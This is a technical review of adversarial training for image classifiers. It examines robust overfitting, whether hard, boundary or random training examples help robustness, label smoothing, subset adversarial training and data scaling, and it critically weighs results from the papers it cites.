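As adversarial training goes on, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on the test images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, credit Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter with pointing this out in 2020. Early stopping, which uses the model saved before the decline, limits the damage but doesn't explain why test accuracy falls.

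The proposed explanation is memorisation. A network memorises an image if it classifies the image correctly only because it trained on it. On this account, a network late in training has already learned the patterns that many images share, so it can reduce its loss further only by memorising the attacked versions of hard images. Memorising them doesn't help it classify new images and may make its answers easier to change.

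Liu and colleagues tested this by ranking the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all of training and dividing them into ten groups. They then tracked each group's loss during adversarial training. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Later, the loss on the harder groups fell fastest, and robust error on the test set rose during that period. The timing fits the explanation, but other things also change late in training, so it doesn't show that the hard images caused the error to rise.

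Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by training on 10,000 images at a time, with equal numbers from each class. Robust overfitting did not occur with the easiest images, but it did with random ones. It was worse with the hardest images, and adversarial training on them failed altogether, although ordinary training on them still gave reasonable test accuracy. They also estimated an upper bound on how fast each adversarially trained model's output can change as its input changes, and it was about 39 times higher for the hardest images than for the easiest. Such bounds can be far above the true value, so the ordering is more informative than the ratio.

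They also proved a version of the result for a linear classifier. In their setting, the data come from several groups that differ only in how far apart the two classes are, and every training example comes from one group, l. The classifier's robust error over all groups is then

$$\mathcal{R}(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(\epsilon-r_k\,g(r_l)\big)$$

Here pₖ is the share of group k, and rₖ is the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the two centres. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The function g measures how closely the classifier's direction matches the true one, and it increases with r_l. When the classes are close together, random noise makes up more of each training example, so the learned direction is less accurate and robust error is higher. The gap between training on easy and hard groups also widens as ε grows.

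This theorem compares training only on hard examples with training only on easy ones, so it doesn't show that adding hard examples to easy ones does harm. Liu and colleagues found that when they started with the easiest images and added harder ones, robust accuracy improved as long as they used early stopping.

### Why an attack makes hard images harder

Hyungyu Lee and colleagues make a more detailed case in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They measure an image's hardness by how often the model misclassifies it during training. In their experiments, robust overfitting began when the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, dropped to a tenth. From then on, robust accuracy rose on the 10,000 hardest training images and fell on the test set, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images stayed the same.

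A simple linear model suggests why this happens in adversarial training. The logit margin is the distance to the boundary, and an example's influence on each update shrinks as that distance grows. An attack of size ε brings the example closer by ε. With ε = 1, the influence of an example at distance 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.50, while that of an example at distance 4 rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. The attack therefore increases the harder example's influence much more. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where larger perturbation budgets greatly increased the average error on hard images but barely changed it on easy ones.

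Not everyone blames hard images for robust overfitting. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Chaojian Yu and colleagues try to prevent overfitting on images with a small loss, which are usually the easy ones.

### Removing the hardest images

The main evidence that hard images do harm comes from experiments that remove them. Lee and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and tested it with adaptive auto attack, which is strong and serves the same purpose as AutoAttack.

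| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Redundancy could explain why a model trained on fewer images loses little robustness, but not why it gains some. The comparison lacks a random control, although removing 10,000 random images would probably give a result between the other two. The 1.6-point gain in robustness comes with a 2.5-point loss in clean accuracy, so the hard images do teach the model something useful about unaltered images.

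In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the share of images they removed between zero and 35%. Robust accuracy rose as the share increased to about 20%, then began to fall. The model trained on every image for the first 90 of 110 passes over the data, and without the hard images for the last 20. The experiment therefore shows that hard images do harm in the last 20 passes, when memorisation sets in, but they might have been useful before that. Removing them so late also saves little computation.

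The benefit of removing the hardest examples depends on the perturbation budget and on the attack used to test the model. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 8/255 and by 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255. With TRADES, it raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points at 8/255 but lowered it at both smaller budgets. Against PGD, the same removal at 8/255 lowered robust accuracy from 56.44% to 56.18%, so researchers who used only PGD would have found no benefit.

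Class balance may explain part of the gain. The hard images are mainly birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs, so removing them also changes the mix of classes. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images regardless of class, robust accuracy with TRADES rose from 54.08% to 54.64%, but when they removed the hardest 10% of each class, it rose only to 54.22%. They repeated the comparison with three other measures of hardness, and each time the balanced version was within 0.1 points of the result for the full dataset.

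The gain might come from training less on difficult classes, regardless of which of their images are removed. Or the harmful images might be concentrated in those classes, in which case balanced removal leaves many of them in and removes harmless images elsewhere. A control that removed random images in the same class proportions as the hard set would distinguish these explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report how much their results vary between runs, which matters for differences of half a point.

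### Training on hard images alone

Lee and colleagues also trained models on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images.

| Training | Test | 10,000 easiest | 10,000 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean accuracy | 78.46% | 77.60% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | 61.63% | 19.92% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy | 39.56% | 8.68% |

The two sets are almost equally useful for ordinary training. In adversarial training, however, the hard images produce a model with robust accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues found a similar failure with class-balanced sets, which suggests that class proportions don't explain the difference. Hard images may still be useful in a full dataset. A network might need to learn from easy images how to recognize ordinary dogs robustly before it can learn from an unusual one.

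Lee and colleagues tested for memorisation by training one model on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those 5,000 images, and the second scored 0%. When they held out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the model still classified many of them correctly under attack.

The 0% is probably due largely to how the images were chosen. The 5,000 hardest images are those that a model misclassified most often during training, so a model that has never seen them is likely to get them wrong too, especially under attack. The 100% is more informative because it shows that the network eventually fits even these images under attack, in ways it couldn't have learned from the other 45,000.

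Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence by replacing the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 45.67%, compared with 46.07% with the correct labels and 48.81% without the images. Results with TRADES were similar. The correct labels of these images therefore made almost no difference to robustness by the end of training, though clean accuracy fell from 86.82% to 82.31% with random labels. Because these figures come from the end of training, after robust overfitting, they don't rule out that the correct labels were useful earlier.

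### A model with memorisation features

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a two-class model that adds a third kind of feature to the robust and non-robust ones. A memorisation feature behaves like a robust feature on the training images but like a non-robust one on new images. Each entry of an input is a random number with variance one, and its average depends on the label y, which is +1 or −1:

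| Entry | Normal example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | ηy | Fixed at 0 |
| Each non-robust feature | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation feature | Fixed at 0 | ηy in training, βηy on new data |

The attacker can move each entry by ε, where βη < ε < η. That is enough to reverse the average of a non-robust feature but not that of a robust one. Adversarial training of a linear classifier, sign(w·x + b), therefore gives the non-robust features no weight. With m normal and n hard training examples, the weights on the robust and memorisation features are

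$$w_{\text{rob}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

For 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weights are about 0.97 and 0.24. Lee and colleagues use these weights to prove that clean and robust accuracy trade off against each other on hard test examples, and that adding hard examples lowers both on normal ones.

The result for robust accuracy on hard test examples largely restates the assumption that defines them. They have no feature that survives the attack, so no classifier could use their features to resist it. If training includes no hard examples, the classifier ignores all their features, gives them all the label determined by b, and is right half the time. Adding hard examples makes the classifier put weight on the memorisation feature, which the attacker can reverse on new data, so robust accuracy falls below 50%.

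For normal test examples, the result depends on a different assumption. Their robust accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\eta-\epsilon+g)+\Phi(\eta-\epsilon-g)\big],\qquad g=\frac{b\,\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

The number of hard examples, n, appears only in g, where b multiplies it, so adding hard examples has no effect if b is zero. The proof assumes that b is not zero, but the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other, so the data give no reason to favour either one.

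Even with a large b, the effect in the theorem is small. If η − ε and b are both 0.5 and there are 40,000 normal examples, adding 10,000 hard ones lowers robust accuracy on normal examples from 67.07% to 66.95%. In the experiment, removing 10,000 hard images raised robust accuracy over the whole test set by 1.6 points. The theorem neatly describes the memorisation explanation but provides little independent evidence for it.

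### Do hard images really lack robust features?

The key assumption, that hard examples contain no robust feature, therefore needs to be tested experimentally. Lee and colleagues support it with the 0% robust accuracy on held-out hard images. They argue that if those images contained robust features, a model trained on the rest of the dataset would recognise them. But it might not if the features were too rare to appear in the rest. The model might also fail if an image contained a robust feature of its own class but a stronger one of another, such as a cat photographed in a pose typical of dogs.

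Their results with smaller budgets also count against the assumption. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 22.54% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, more than twice the rate of random guessing, so some features of hard images survive small attacks. At 4/255, robust accuracy was only 9.04%, which suggests that those features are weak. Because the definition of a robust feature depends on the budget, it is more accurate to say that hard images have weaker robust features than that they have none.

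Lee and colleagues accept something close to this when they discuss practical methods. They point out that real images may not divide cleanly into normal and hard ones, and they replace the two types with a scale on which the robust feature gradually weakens. This also fits the turning point at 20%. Beyond it, any further images removed from training probably have robust features strong enough to be worth learning.

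### Keeping hard images with softer labels

If memorisation is the problem, it may be enough to reduce the pressure to memorise. Ordinary labels ask the model to give the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing asks for a lower probability, λ, and divides the rest among the other classes. Lee and colleagues smooth each image's label in proportion to its hardness:

$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

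Here sᵢ is the image's hardness on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the target probability for the hardest image. With λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the model's target probability is 1 for the easiest image and 0.5 for the hardest.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| Smooth all labels equally | 86.96% | 51.99% |
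| Smooth in proportion to hardness | 87.13% | 54.03% |

The equal-smoothing run had almost the same average amount of smoothing, so the gain seems to depend on which images receive it. Giving the same smoothing values to random images would be a closer control. Smoothing by hardness also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, STL-10 (larger photographs) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On SVHN, the gain under PGD was misleading: accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues compare this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become less useful to the attack without an equal gain in robustness.

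Smoothing did better than removal, which counts against the claim that models can learn nothing robust from hard images. The harm seems to come from training the model to be fully confident on them. Using the same hardness score to reduce their weight in the loss also raised robust accuracy, to 53.20%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.10%.

How the weight is reduced seems to matter a lot. Liu and colleagues weighted images by the probability the model currently assigned to the correct class under attack. In a fast form of adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. When Lee and colleagues used the same weighting in standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 21.93%. One possible reason is that these weights emphasise what the model has already learned, so it may never learn the rest.

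Part of the benefit of smoothing may also come from reducing overfitting in general. Smoothing by hardness added 1.1 points with plain TRADES, but only about half as much when training also included adversarial weight perturbation, which reduces overfitting by disturbing the network's parameters during training.

### EasyCore

The easy images in *The Easy Path to Robustness* come from EasyCore, a selection method by Pranav Ramesh and colleagues. It keeps the images with the lowest average input gradient norm:

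$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y)\big\|_2$$

Here θᵢ are the parameters of an ordinary model after pass i, and N is the number of passes. In a two-dimensional example with 1,200 points, a network trained on the easiest 720 had a smoother boundary than one trained on all 1,200.

Ramesh and colleagues report gains of up to 7% under ordinary training and up to 5% under adversarial training. The 7% figure is weak evidence of robustness in the usual sense, because the models never trained on attacks and were tested against a very small one. The test was a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/2550, a tenth of the usual size and too small to move any colour value by even one step on the scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-100, training on the easiest 60% of examples gave 31.88% accuracy under this attack, compared with 24.45% for a random 60%. On CIFAR-10, however,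 the easiest 20% did worse than a random 20% (51.71% compared with 54.53%).

The results for adversarial training are more relevant. The models were trained with TRADES and tested with a 20-step PGD attack at the full budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, training on the easiest 20% of images gave 19.90% robust accuracy, compared with 14.05% for a random 20%. With 60% of the images, the figures were 25.53% and 22.40%. These gaps are much larger than the reported variation between runs. However, Ramesh and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and PGD can indicate the wrong direction for an effect, as it did when Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10%.

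The tables for adversarial training also have no result for the whole dataset. They show that easy images usually make a better small training set than random ones, but this does not establish that hard images do harm. Typical images may just be the most useful ones when a model can see only a fifth of the data. A fixed set of easy images was also not always the best choice. On CIFAR-10, a rival method that chose a new subset every 20 passes, and so could bring hard images back, did better with 5% and 20% of the data, though not with 60%.

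### Mislabelled, atypical and sensitive images

Supporters of the boundary hypothesis can reply that these experiments concern hard images, not the sensitive ones they have in mind. When Liu and colleagues looked at the hardest images in CIFAR-10, they found that some were ambiguous or mislabelled. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", forcing the model to answer "dog" throughout a neighbourhood of that photograph could easily damage the boundary, but this has no bearing on whether correctly labelled images near the boundary are useful.

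The reply works best against Lee and colleagues' removal experiments. They count mistakes on unaltered images for their smoothing method, and they seem to use the same measure when removing images. If the model keeps getting an image wrong without an attack, BulletTrain would treat it as an outlier, so the two views have similar implications for these images. Outliers also made up about a fifth of CIFAR-10 in BulletTrain's TRADES runs, close to the share at which removal stopped helping.

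But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 77.60% clean accuracy, which would hardly be possible if most of their labels were wrong. Most of these images are probably correctly labelled but atypical, such as an animal seen from an unusual angle. An atypical image can still be a boundary example if the model eventually learns to classify it correctly when it isn't attacked.

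The reply is also weaker against Liu and colleagues because they measured difficulty by the loss on attacked images. An image that is easy to classify when unaltered but easy to push across the boundary can count as hard by that measure. In their linear analysis, the hardest training examples are the support vectors, which inspired the boundary hypothesis. Lee and colleagues likewise define a hard example in their linear model as one closer to the boundary, although in their experiments they select images that are repeatedly misclassified.

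A direct test of the reply would split the 10,000 hardest images into those the model classifies correctly when unaltered and those it misclassifies, then remove each group separately. If only the misclassified images did harm, the boundary hypothesis would be unaffected. If removing the correctly classified images also raised robust accuracy, some of the images that should be most useful according to the hypothesis would be making the model less robust.

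## The case that robustness comes from varied examples across the dataset

A third view is that a network becomes robust by learning patterns that many images share. If so, training needs attacked examples that cover those patterns, and a random sample of the dataset may cover them as well as a carefully chosen one. Ranking training images by closeness to the boundary or by difficulty, as the boundary hypothesis and the case against hard examples do, would then matter little. The main evidence comes from an experiment in which most of the training images are never attacked.

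### Subset adversarial training

Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, divide the training set into two parts, A and B, before training begins. The network learns from both parts, but the attack alters only the images in A:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)\in A} w_A \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;+\;\sum_{(x,y)\in B} w_B\,L(\theta,\,x,\,y)$$

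Both weights are 1 unless stated otherwise. The images in B stay in training but are never attacked. BulletTrain regroups the images in every batch and may eventually attack almost any of them. Here the division is fixed, so the network can resist attacks on images like those in B only if what it learned from A carries over.

To rank images by difficulty, Losch and colleagues first train an ordinary network and record its prediction entropy on every image after each pass over the data. They then average over all M passes:

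$$H(x)=\frac1M\sum_{e=1}^{M}\Big(-\sum_i p_{e,i}(x)\,\log p_{e,i}(x)\Big)$$

Here p is the probability that the network gives to class i after pass e. With ten classes, the entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten are equally likely. An image with high average entropy counts as hard. The ranking comes from a network that has never trained on attacks, so the measure of difficulty is separate from the effect of adversarial training.

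The main experiments use a seven-step PGD attack with a Euclidean budget, which limits the perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel value. The budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 3.0 for ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. Full adversarial training reaches 69.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this setting, which isn't comparable with results under a per-pixel limit of 8/255. Losch and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a tenth of the held-out images to choose which saved model to keep, and on the rest to get the final result. This makes weak attacks and robust overfitting less likely to explain the results than in most experiments on this question.

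### How robustness spreads between classes

When Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked only the cat images, the network reached 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes. Attacking only the car images gave 17.1%, the lowest figure for any class. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to zero for every class, so even attacking only the cars during training made the network more robust on the other classes.

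Trucks resemble cars more than they resemble any animal, yet attacking cars gave only 35% robust accuracy on trucks, compared with 53% from attacking cats and 56% from attacking birds. Full adversarial training gave 81%. The network may have learned from attacked birds to rely less on fragile textures that occur in all kinds of photographs, since it can hardly have learned the shape of a truck from them.

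In a further test, Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, consisting of 2,500 rodent pictures from CIFAR-100, and attacked only those pictures during training. The rodents were less than 5% of the enlarged training set. Robust accuracy on the original ten classes rose to 33.3%.

However, transfer depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Attacking cats gave 58.0% on the other classes with half the usual budget and 12.0% with twice the budget. Attacking cars gave 27.6% and 3.1%. A few attacked examples of one kind seem to be enough for resistance to small perturbations but not to large ones.

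The single-class runs may also understate how much robustness carries over to other classes. When only cats were attacked, robust accuracy on cats was 50%, compared with 41% from full adversarial training. For cars, it was 94% compared with 85%. The network may have learned to treat traces of an attack as evidence for the attacked class, since no other class carried them in training. That would raise robust accuracy on the attacked class and lower it on the other nine.

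Animal classes transferred best and also had the highest entropy, which fits the idea that harder examples are more useful. On CIFAR-10, attacking the hardest classes first beat attacking random classes until eight of the ten classes were included. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, random classes gave about the same overall robust accuracy as the hardest ones.

### Hard, easy and random subsets

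Losch and colleagues then chose individual images instead of whole classes. Attacking the hardest images first gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Images attacked | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.1% | 91.9% |
| 10,000 | 59.1% | 91.2% |
| 15,000 | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| 25,000 | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| All 50,000 | 69.0% | 89.2% |

Attacking a tenth of the training images gave about three quarters of the robust accuracy reached by attacking all of them, and going from half the images to all of them added only 2.7 points. Attacking half the images also nearly matched attacking all of them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

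Random subsets did about as well as subsets of the hardest images at every size, and results varied little from one random subset to another. Choosing the easiest images first was clearly worse on all three datasets, which would have looked like good evidence for the boundary hypothesis if random subsets had not been tested.

The result applies even to the smallest subsets. A random 5,000 of the 50,000 images contains, on average, only 500 of the 5,000 hardest, yet the network is about as robust as with the 5,000 hardest. Losch and colleagues conclude that closeness to the boundary plays a secondary role and suggest that the diversity of the training data matters more. A weaker form of the proximity claim still holds, since attacking only the easiest images wastes effort. Ye and colleagues, in contrast, found that small-margin images beat random ones by 10 points, though the re-run by Asante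 and colleagues did not reproduce that gap on CIFAR-10.

Supporters of the boundary hypothesis could object that entropy is a poor measure of distance, but Losch and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-100 with two other rankings. One used the variance measure from BulletTrain, and the other used how much an image's gradients vary during training. With 5,000 attacked images, robust accuracy was 21.0% with entropy, 22.3% with BulletTrain's measure and 21.9% with the gradient measure. With 25,000, it was 38.0%, 38.1% and 38.8%, respectively. This only partly answers the objection, because all three measures could miss the true distance in the same way.

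A better objection, which also applies to EasyCore, is that the ranking is fixed and comes from an ordinary network, whose boundary may differ from the robust network's. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a permanent list of valuable images, but it doesn't rule out that a list updated in every batch would help.

The hardest images may include the most useful and the most harmful ones. If mislabelled photographs cancelled out the benefit of good boundary examples, the hardest subset could perform the same as a random one even though distance mattered. There is some evidence that hard images can do harm. When Losch and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8/255 budget on each pixel value, attacking only the hardest tenth of the training images gave 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random and easy tenths did not fail like this. Using more, smaller attack steps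 reduced the problem but did not remove it. The networks still trained on the other nine tenths unaltered, so a shortage of easy images can't be the only reason training on hard images fails. A fairer test of the boundary hypothesis would exclude images that the ordinary network misclassifies, then compare the remaining images nearest the boundary with a random set.

The poor results for easy images seem to conflict with EasyCore, where easy subsets usually beat random ones, but EasyCore removes all the other images. Attacking typical images may add little when the network already learns the typical patterns from a full set of unaltered images.

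### Has anyone tested diversity itself?

Losch and colleagues propose diversity as the explanation because difficulty failed to explain the results, but they never varied diversity while holding other things constant. Redundancy would also explain the results, and in that case the variety of the images may matter no more than their difficulty.

Two of their results together give a rough test of whether variety between classes matters. Attacking the 5,000 cats gave 39.0% robust accuracy over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, while attacking the 5,000 hardest images from any class gave 52.1%. The number of attacked images, the attack and the budget were the same. Cats are the hardest class, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap, and variety between classes probably matters. But some of the gap could come from the network learning to associate attacks with cats, and the comparison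 doesn't test variety within a class.

A direct test would compare two attacked subsets with the same size, class mix and average difficulty. One would contain groups of very similar images, and the other would spread its images as widely as possible across a robust network's feature space. If the second subset gave higher robust accuracy, diversity would explain the gain. If both gave the same robust accuracy, redundancy would be enough to explain why random subsets work well.

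### Transfer to new tasks

Robust accuracy on the original dataset is only indirect evidence of what a network has learned. Losch and colleagues get somewhat more direct evidence by reusing the network's features on a different dataset. They freeze the network, replace its last layer with a small new classifier and train only that classifier on the new task. Any resistance to attack must then come largely from the frozen features.

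Robustness at first transferred poorly when only a subset of the training data was attacked. With 10 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes attacked and all images weighted equally, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8%. It rose to 30% when Losch and colleagues set w_A, the weight on each attacked image, to |B|/|A|, so that the attacked and unaltered parts had equal total weight. They then gave the attacked part between two and ten times the total weight of the rest. For 10 attacked classes, this meant a weight of 18 on each attacked image. Robust and clean accuracy on the unattacked CIFAR-100 classes became low, but transfer to CIFAR-10 improved.

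With this weighting, attacking 30% of the images gave nearly the same robustness on new tasks as attacking all of them. This held for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet-200 to Caltech-256 and Flowers-102. Attacking 30% was slightly better for CIFAR-10 and Flowers-102. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, attacking 5,000 images was enough to match full adversarial training. Hard images again transferred better than easy ones, and random images were competitive with hard ones. On Flowers-102, random images were consistently the best choice.

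Losch and colleagues suggest that the attacked 30% is enough to learn all the robust features that carry over to new tasks. That may be too strong, since a new task may need only some of the features that the original dataset requires. The result still makes it less likely that robustness in these experiments consists of separate adjustments to the boundary around each attacked image, because removing the last layer for a new task also removes the original boundary.

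### A model in which every example counts

In a support vector machine, examples far from the boundary have no influence. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse a problem that a very different classifier can solve, one in which every example has the same weight. Their Gaussian model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. An example with label y is a random point around one of two opposite centres:

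$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector θ* has d entries and length √d, so a typical entry has size about 1. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is the average of all the training examples after multiplying each by its label:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

Schmidt and colleagues set the noise σ to a small constant times d^(1/4). Noise this large hides the signal in any one entry, but it largely cancels out across thousands of entries, so a single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

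An attack that can change every entry of the input by ε prevents this cancelling, because it moves each entry in the direction that lowers the score. The total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. With one training example, those entries are mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so the attack can lower the score by about εd^(5/4). The useful part of the score, w·θ*, is only about d, so the attack succeeds once ε is much above d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n, so the classifier becomes robust when εd^(5/4)/√n falls below d, which requires n to be about ε²√d.

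Schmidt and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, this many examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. They also prove that no learning method can succeed with far fewer. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error of any method is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. That number ignores the constants and isn't a prediction for real images, but it gives an idea of how the gap grows with input size.

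The lower bound applies to every method that learns from n examples, including methods that first select a subset of them. If a dataset is too small, choosing its boundary examples carefully can't make up for the shortage. The bound doesn't show that a method must train on all n examples, because a rule that examines the full dataset and keeps a tenth of it has still used information from the examples it discards.

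Robust learning doesn't always need more data than ordinary learning. In a second model, every entry is either +1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 removes small perturbations and needs no extra examples. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted almost all of its attacked training images but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test set. They suggest the dataset may be too small.

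### An invented illustration

An invented example shows how selection by distance affects an averaging classifier. It uses a Euclidean attack because the arithmetic is simpler than for the per-entry attacks in the theorems. There are 100 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, each class centre is 2σ from the origin, and the attacker can move an example by σ.

Multiplying each example by its label puts them all around one centre. The classifier is then right when the example's component along w is positive, and right under attack when that component exceeds σ. If φ is the angle between w and the true direction θ*, this component has mean 2σ cos φ and standard deviation σ, so

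$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Phi(2\cos\varphi-1)$$

With Φ defined as before, a perfect direction has cos φ = 1, which gives Φ(1), or 84.1%.

Averaging k examples gives a vector with length mσ along the true direction, where m is their average position in units of σ. Each of the other 99 dimensions contributes random noise with variance σ²/k. The angle is therefore approximately

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+99/k}}$$

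For all 1,000 examples, m is 2 and 99/k is 0.099, so cos φ is 0.988 and robust accuracy is 83.5%. For a random 300, m is still 2 but 99/k rises to 0.33. The 300 examples nearest the true boundary are roughly the lowest 30% of a normal distribution centred on 2. They average 1.16 below the centre, so m is 0.84. For the farthest 300, m is 3.16.

| Examples averaged | m | 99/k | cos φ | Robust accuracy |
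|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.099 | 0.988 | 83.5% |
| 300 nearest the boundary | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.826 | 74% |
| 300 at random | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.961 | 82% |
| 300 farthest from the boundary | 3.16 | 0.33 | 0.984 | 83% |

The three smaller sets contain the same amount of noise, but the nearest examples contain much less signal. About 23 of the 1,000 examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and the nearest set includes almost all of them. Choosing the nearest 300 only from the correct side raises m to 0.98 and robust accuracy to about 77%, which is still worse than a random choice. Training on attacked copies doesn't change these results, because the attack shifts the average back along its own direction, which leaves the boundary where it was.

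By contrast, deleting the farthest examples would not move the boundary of a support vector machine trained on the same data. If a flat boundary separates the 1,000 examples, the machine will generally have at most 101 support vectors, one for each of its 100 weights and one for its constant. Training on only the 300 examples nearest its boundary would therefore produce the same boundary. That boundary is still no better than the average's, because for round Gaussian classes with known spread, the average contains all the sample's information about θ*, and the support vector machine discards much of it.

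The value of a boundary example thus depends on the learning method as well as the data. A network trained with cross-entropy falls between the two, since examples far from the boundary have less influence but still have some. The illustration is also better evidence for the benefit of sample size than of diversity, because all the examples come from the same two distributions and adding more helps by cancelling out their independent errors.

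### What extra and generated data have added

If robust learning needs more examples, adding data should help, and in practice it does. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Data doesn't account for all of that gain, because larger networks and better training methods also contributed. But all the top models on RobustBench use generated images as extra training data, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025).

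The images usually come from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network on 300 million generated CIFAR-10 images and reached 74% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. They also trained many smaller networks on between 5 and 100 million images and fitted a formula for the test loss under attack:

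$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of different training images. The loss falls as either grows, but each further gain requires a larger increase, and the loss never drops below E'. Both B' and E' depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. Adding images helps more when they are closer to real ones. With ten times more computation, the best choice was to increase the data about 1.9 times for the worst generator tested and about 2.7 times for one of the better ones, and to spend the rest on a larger network.

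The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because some of the images no longer looked like their original class. The limit may therefore be due more to the test than to the networks.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that more data also improved certified robustness, where a proof guarantees that no permitted perturbation changes the answer. The gains continued when the extra images were generated. For one family of networks, which limits how fast the output can change, the gains eventually faded unless the network also grew.

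Recent results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Across the range of dataset sizes, the fitted success rate falls only from about 36% to 23%. This may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. DINOv2 models, trained on a carefully selected dataset, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much data. The attacks included masks, corruptions and style changes of unlimited size, and most of the models had no adversarial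 training, so the results are only loosely relevant to robustness against PGD or AutoAttack.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, treat adversarial training on diffusion-generated images as the state of the art. They use 1, 20 or 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10 and 4 million for ImageNet, and consider generated data arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting. They also improved clean and robust accuracy by training the classifier's internal response to an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's response to the same picture. Both techniques made features easier to separate, but the generated images did so by leading the network to learn features with fewer independent directions of variation, so more varied training images apparently do not always produce more varied features.

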